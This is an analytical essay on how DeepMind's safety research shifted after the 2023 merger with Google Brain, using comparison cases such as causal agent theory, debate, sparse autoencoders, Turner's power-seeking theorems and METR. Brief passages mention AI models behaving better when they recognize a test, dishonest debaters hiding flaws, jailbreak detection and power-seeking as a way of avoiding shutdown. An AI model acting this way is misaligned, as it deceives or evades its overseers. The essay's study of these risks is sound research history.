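Google replied that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on its models and products. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reported more specific assurances from Helen King, the DeepMind vice president who leads the team. She said the team would keep its direction, headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind, and that Google would continue to support outside publication.

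If Google keeps these promises, they will address the concern about access but do less to protect independence. A team that finds a serious weapons risk in Gemini will now report it within a division whose job includes persuading governments to trust Google. The company also reversed its reasoning from 2024, when it moved responsibility teams into DeepMind because they needed to be near the people building the models, by moving 90 people out two years later so that they could be near other responsibility teams.

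The transfer took place during a larger reorganization. Hassabis had become chairman earlier in August, and Kavukcuoglu began running daily operations from California, reporting to Pichai. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that the aim was to speed up Gemini, whose 3.5 Pro version was late. DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing its separation from the rest of Google. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

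This is a record of managers moving risk staff against the wishes of some of them. It comes more than three years after the merger and concerns the responsibility team, not Shah's researchers. It shows that Google's managers are willing to override safety staff about where they work, but it doesn't establish whether they did anything similar in 2023.

### Before and after April 2023

The shift in the Alignment team's research was well under way before the merger. The team had begun moving away from its earlier topics by May 2022, and capability evaluations were one of its big bets by March 2023.

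But April 2023 may be too late a dividing line. The company had been alarmed since late 2022, and its leaders were already coordinating the two groups' work when the February 2023 workshop on capability tests and the March plan took place. Someone who favors the corporate explanation could reasonably argue that DeepMind's researchers anticipated the changes and prepared for them.

Two facts count against this. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Krakovna was already proposing better monitoring of what models can do. And DeepMind's researchers wrote their framework for capability tests with people from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies Google was trying to catch. Such a collaboration fits researchers who wanted the whole industry to run these tests better than it fits a company preparing its own product for market.

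The merger more clearly affected how the researchers did this work. By the spring of 2023 they had tried their tests on DeepMind's own models, but from then on the models that mattered were the Gemini models. The testing also grew from a few researchers' project into a large operation, and its schedule came to depend on when Google wanted to release the next model. An independent DeepMind would probably have tested its models too, but with less money and fewer launches to keep up with.

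The emphasis on misuse, which the 2022 reviews had left out, is the best candidate for a change of direction after the merger. Google had an obvious reason to care what its many customers might do with a model, and so did the governments that were then asking AI companies for safety policies. The researchers also had their own reasons to study misuse, since the models of 2023 were much closer to being able to help a criminal than to being able to escape human control.

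Even this change could have happened without anyone leaving misalignment work. Suppose the team had 20 people at the end of 2022, all of whom kept working on alignment while the team grew at the reported rates to 38 by August 2024. If all 18 newcomers worked on misuse, nearly half the team would have been studying it by then.

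## Comparison cases: research that survived and shifts at other organizations

The merger, the spread of language models and the researchers' changes of mind all happened within about three years, so we can only partly separate their effects by studying DeepMind's alignment research alone. Other research offers some tests. If the merger pushed out work with no use in a product, DeepMind's other theoretical projects should have ended too. If it turned safety researchers into capability testers, those who never went through it should have been slower to make the same change.

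### Causal theory

Everitt's work on incentives is the closest comparison to the work on impact measures. Both began at DeepMind at about the same time and dealt with badly chosen rewards, and Everitt's was at least as far removed from Google's products.

His group's 2021 criteria for spotting incentives assumed that someone had already drawn the right diagram and knew which parts of it were agents. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues tried to replace that assumption with experiments. They defined an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, and gave algorithms for finding such systems.

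In their example, a mouse on an icy floor can go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that heads right gets it with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

A mouse counts as an agent because, if someone moved the cheese so that it was usually on the left and the mouse found out, the mouse would head left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. By this definition, a trained network that has stopped learning is usually not an agent either, though the network together with its training process is.

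Kenton and colleagues posted this eight months before the merger, so it shows only that the research was healthy at that point. Two later results are better evidence. In February 2024, Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to cope with a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. They reconstruct the model by blending different changes and finding the blend at which the agent switches decisions. But the theorems cover only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as labeling a picture, so they don't apply to side effects like breaking a vase.

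Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, moved to environments that the agent does change. They proved that any agent able to achieve a wide range of goals with several stages must have learned to predict the effects of its actions, and that researchers can recover those predictions by giving it either-or goals and watching which option it pursues. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. If the agent's chance of success is at most a fraction δ below the best possible, for goals with up to n stages, then the error in the recovered probability is no more than

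√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.11 when the agent can handle 51 stages and 0.03 when it can handle 501. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need to have learned a model of its environment. In experiments on a random world with 20 states, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The proof covers only fully observable environments and doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan.

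This result bears on side effects, though Richens and colleagues don't discuss impact penalties. A penalty with an inaction baseline needs a forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing, and nobody had one outside a simulator. If capable agents contain such forecasts, researchers might be able to extract them. Richens and colleagues do suggest using extracted models to check the safety of plans and to build in concepts such as harm. An environment with twenty states is much simpler than an office, but two years after the merger DeepMind's theorists were still producing tools that the side-effects researchers could have used.

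The causal work also changed. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) replaced the yes-or-no definition of an agent with a continuous measure and removed the need to assume which variables represent an agent's utility. By July 2026, according to Shah and Farquhar, the team was developing ways to measure goal-directedness in language models.

This flexibility is probably a large part of why causal theory lasted. Its theorems apply to any agent that meets their assumptions, so a theorist can keep proving things about agents while the main method of building them changes. An impact penalty, by contrast, has to work inside a particular training process. Everitt's continued interest also helped, whereas the person who had led the side-effects work moved to other subjects.

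The survival of this research suggests that the merger did not end all work without a commercial use. The merger may still have had a milder effect, because a few theorists cost little to employ, and nobody has published figures on how many people worked on causal theory before and after April 2023.

### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, who should find their argument easier to follow than the original problem. Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Their theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which left open whether a real system would have enough to argue honestly.

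Seven months after the merger, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, closed part of this gap. They proved that, for problems whose solutions people could check with long but feasible effort, the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. They also proved that a human judging such a debate has to check only a fixed number of steps, however long the work is. For example, a person training a model to draft contracts might read only a few sentences of each one. However, the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check.

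A debate that breaks a problem into parts avoids this burden, but a dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard claims, so that everyone knows there is a flaw somewhere and nobody can find it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one system makes the claims and the other gives each a probability of being true. The first must then identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If it can't locate the flaw either, it can't do this reliably, and it loses. Correct arguments that depend on very precise probabilities also lose. Three outside coauthors found and repaired an error in an early version of the main theorem.

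Irving finished his part of that paper at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so the research continued after he left Google. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since extended the 2023 results to protocols in which a single system presents an argument without an opponent.

The experiments went less well. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), weaker language models judged debates between stronger ones. The judges did better after a debate than after questioning a single "consultant", a weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. In August 2024, the team reported that on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, a debate gave the judge no advantage over answering alone.

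The team kept working on debate. It thought the debaters' arguments were quite good but the judges were poor, so it began training better judges. By July 2026, according to Shah and Farquhar, most of the team's oversight effort was going into unpublished debate experiments.

So disappointing results did not by themselves end a line of research, at least when the researchers had an explanation they could test and still thought the problem was central. It also helped that debate fit the team's threat model, in which people sometimes reward a language model for wrong answers. Debate could one day help products too, for example by training coding assistants on work too long for anyone to review. Its survival is therefore weaker evidence than that of causal theory against the idea that products influenced the research.

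### Research the team ended

The grokking project ended after it had succeeded scientifically. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attributed grokking, a network's sudden late improvement on new examples, to competition between a mechanism that memorizes and one that applies a general rule. The general mechanism takes longer to learn but gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. Because training penalizes large weights, this mechanism gradually takes over.

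Memorizing becomes less efficient with every added example, while the general rule stays equally efficient, so the two should be equally efficient at some critical amount of data. The researchers predicted that a network that had already grokked would lose its ability to generalize if they trained it further on too little data, and that training near the critical amount would produce a network that only partly learned the rule. Both happened, and in one run near the critical amount, the network stopped at 83% accuracy on new examples.

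The team dropped this kind of research for lack of a safety benefit, even though the results were good. The successes in DeepMind's last side-effects paper are therefore no reason to think that something outside the research must have stopped that work.

The work on sparse autoencoders, which are used to find interpretable concepts in a network's activity, ended differently. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described testing them on a practical task, detecting users with harmful intentions, including those who disguised their requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the network's raw activity. The probe was almost perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single autoencoder concept couldn't fit its own training examples. One that used about 20 concepts could, but did clearly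 worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only half the gap.

The researchers wrote that this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups were finding similar things. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could match autoencoders even at jobs where autoencoders had first looked promising, such as spotting poor data. Two DeepMind researchers co-wrote the paper, so it was not fully independent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features and found that they recovered 9% of those features.

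In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team attributed its change in approach partly to its own mistakes. It admitted "significant tactical errors" in 2024, when it had judged autoencoders by how accurately, and with how few active features, they reproduced a network's activity instead of trying them on real tasks. The team also cited newer models, which do things worth studying directly, such as behaving better when they recognize a test. The older methods struggled with such behavior.

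Some researchers think the reaction against sparse autoencoders has gone too far. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the failures involve concepts researchers already had in mind, and that autoencoders are still very good at finding concepts nobody was looking for. DeepMind's team partly agrees and still uses them for that purpose.

The record of DeepMind's shift away from autoencoders includes a named experiment, a rival method, a date, and a list of what might bring the team back. Its shift away from side effects is documented only by a vague remark in a 2022 DeepMind job advertisement about moving away from earlier topics. The difference may have an innocent cause. The team had released a large set of autoencoders for other people to build on and owed them an explanation, whereas few outsiders depended on relative reachability.

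The autoencoder test also suggests a way to test an impact penalty today, by comparing it with the simplest alternative, which for a language model would be telling the model what not to break. Nobody could have made this comparison with a gridworld agent in 2020, because it didn't understand instructions.

### Alex Turner's change of direction

Turner invented the other main impact measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), as a doctoral student at Oregon State University. He didn't join Google DeepMind until November 2023, so the merger can't explain anything he did before then.

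In fall 2019, a year before DeepMind's last side-effects paper, he began a mathematical theory of power-seeking. The two projects overlapped for more than two years and shared an idea. AUP penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals, and Turner defined an agent's power in a state s as roughly the average of how well it could pursue them:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s))

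The average is over many possible reward functions R. V(s) is the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect from state s onward, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. An agent choosing which of three rooms to stay in forever can pick the best one, so its power is 3/4. If being switched off were a fourth choice, it would be the best one for only a quarter of the reward functions. Turner proved much more general results, showing that in many environments keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.

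He later doubted how much these theorems mean for real systems, because they treat the reward as the agent's goal. He and a collaborator, Quintin Pope, began questioning that assumption in early 2022, and Shah made a closely related argument about rewards in his 2023 interview. So these doubts, which don't depend on language models, were circulating among safety researchers while DeepMind's Alignment team was changing what it studied.

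At the end of 2022, Turner gave up theory for experiments. He has said he did so because AI was moving fast and he wanted to have a concrete effect, because he was tired of arguing on the forum LessWrong, and because the researcher Andrew Critch had persuaded him that such arguments achieve little. Within weeks he found that he could redirect a maze-solving agent by changing its internal activity, a method called activation steering. In that case he subtracted a pattern associated with cheese. He and his students then used the method on a language model, for example making its writing more positive by adding the difference between its internal activity on "love" and on "hate".

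In October 2024, Turner wrote about his impact research with some affection. He said AI had developed differently from how he imagined in 2018 to 2021, when he expected a longer period of progress through robotics and reinforcement learning. He thought a robot that runs on a language model might still break a vase by accident, but would hardly take a request to clean the room so literally that it smashed vases to save time. He could imagine AUP teaching agents to check with their users before doing anything drastic, but he could also imagine that asking the agents to check would be enough.

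This is the clearest statement from an inventor of an impact measure that language models made the original problem look less pressing. But Turner wrote it in hindsight, after nearly a year at Google. His reasons at the time of the switch were more mixed and included fatigue.

### Testers outside Google

The evaluation group now known as METR began in 2022 as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano had founded, and Beth Barnes led it. At OpenAI in 2020, Barnes had described the trick with hidden flaws that DeepMind's debate theorists later worked on, so she too moved from the theory of overseeing AI to testing what it can do. Her group tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, the same month that Krakovna and Shah named capability evaluations as a big bet. The group became independent later that year.

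METR is a useful comparison because it had no model to sell and had not merged with anyone. It needed cooperation from AI companies, which gave it some reason to do work useful to them. But its existence shows that people worried about the same dangers were turning to the same kind of test before Google reorganized.

The company rules came afterwards, and Google's were not the first.

| Date | Organization | Step |
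|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | DeepMind | Krakovna suggests better monitoring of what models can do |
| 2022 | Alignment Research Center | Barnes starts the evaluation group that becomes METR |
| March 2023 | DeepMind | Capability evaluations are one of the team's big bets |
| April 2023 | Google | DeepMind and Google Brain merge |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework |
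| May 2024 | Google | Frontier Safety Framework |

Anthropic's policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The company committed to pausing training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. OpenAI's framework rated models from low to critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could not release a model that still rated above medium after safeguards. Three months later, Phuong and colleagues published tests of Gemini in much the same areas.

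Some of the people behind this work had also once taken side effects seriously. In 2016, Amodei, Christiano, Chris Olah and three coauthors listed avoiding side effects among five concrete problems in AI safety. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic, and Christiano the Alignment Research Center. None of the three organizations they built or worked at afterwards made impact measures a main part of its safety program.

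The merger was therefore not necessary for this shift. Product pressure in general is harder to rule out as a cause, because Anthropic and OpenAI were selling access to language models by then and competing with Google. Governments were also asking all three companies for safety policies.

### Side effects in academia

There is little sign that research on impact measures thrived at universities after DeepMind left it, which would have suggested that DeepMind's reasons were particular to the company. In its 2025 review of technical AI safety, Arb Research grouped the field's papers and posts into dozens of agendas. Among those for training better-behaved models, the nearest to impact measures is an effort to make AI settle for good enough results instead of pushing for the best. The reviewers spent about two hours on each agenda and expected to miss early work, so they could easily have overlooked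 a few papers. Some research continues, including the 2026 method that adjusts AUP's weight automatically.

Without a year-by-year count of papers, nobody can say how steep the decline was, or whether there was ever much of this work. A large part of the earlier research came from Krakovna's and Turner's groups, and a field that small can shrink because two or three people change their minds. Turner moved on to other work, and David Lindner, who led the main academic critique, went to DeepMind and helped test Gemini.

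### What each case supports

| Case | Researchers' own judgment | Language models | Merger and products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal theory continues | For: Everitt kept at it | Little either way: the theory covers many kinds of agent | Against: no obvious product use |
| Debate continues | For: the team kept it despite weak results | For: it suits models that argue in words | Slightly against: theory continued after the merger |
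| Grokking research ends | For: the team found other work more promising | Little either way | Little either way |
| Autoencoder research shrinks | For: the team published its tests and reasons | Some support: newer models offered better problems | Little either way: usable tools help products, but also safety |
| Turner leaves impact measures | For: he doubted theories that treat reward as a goal | For: he says AI took an unexpected path | Against: he changed before joining Google |
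| METR begins testing | For: its founders chose the work | For: the tests need capable models | Against: no merger and no product |
| Anthropic and OpenAI write rules | Little either way | For: all had strong language models | Against the merger, but not against competition |
| Academic work stays small | Some support: key people moved on | Some support | Slightly against |

The cases are less separate than the table suggests. Krakovna took her stepwise baseline from Turner's group and later built on his theory of power-seeking. Christiano helped invent debate, wrote two of the threat models that DeepMind reviewed, and founded the center where METR began. Many of these people read the same forums, and some had the same funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds a good deal of independent safety research and paid for Arb Research's review. If one persuasive argument spread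 through such a small community, it would look like several groups reaching the same conclusion independently.

This comparison also covers only eight cases, and well-documented ones are more likely to be included. A project that ended quietly because a manager disliked it would probably leave no record to compare.

The two hardest influences to separate are the technology and the competition it set off. Comparing the companies doesn't help, because they got strong language models and commercial rivals at nearly the same time. The best cases are METR and Turner before November 2023, since neither was selling a model and both still moved toward experiments on language models.
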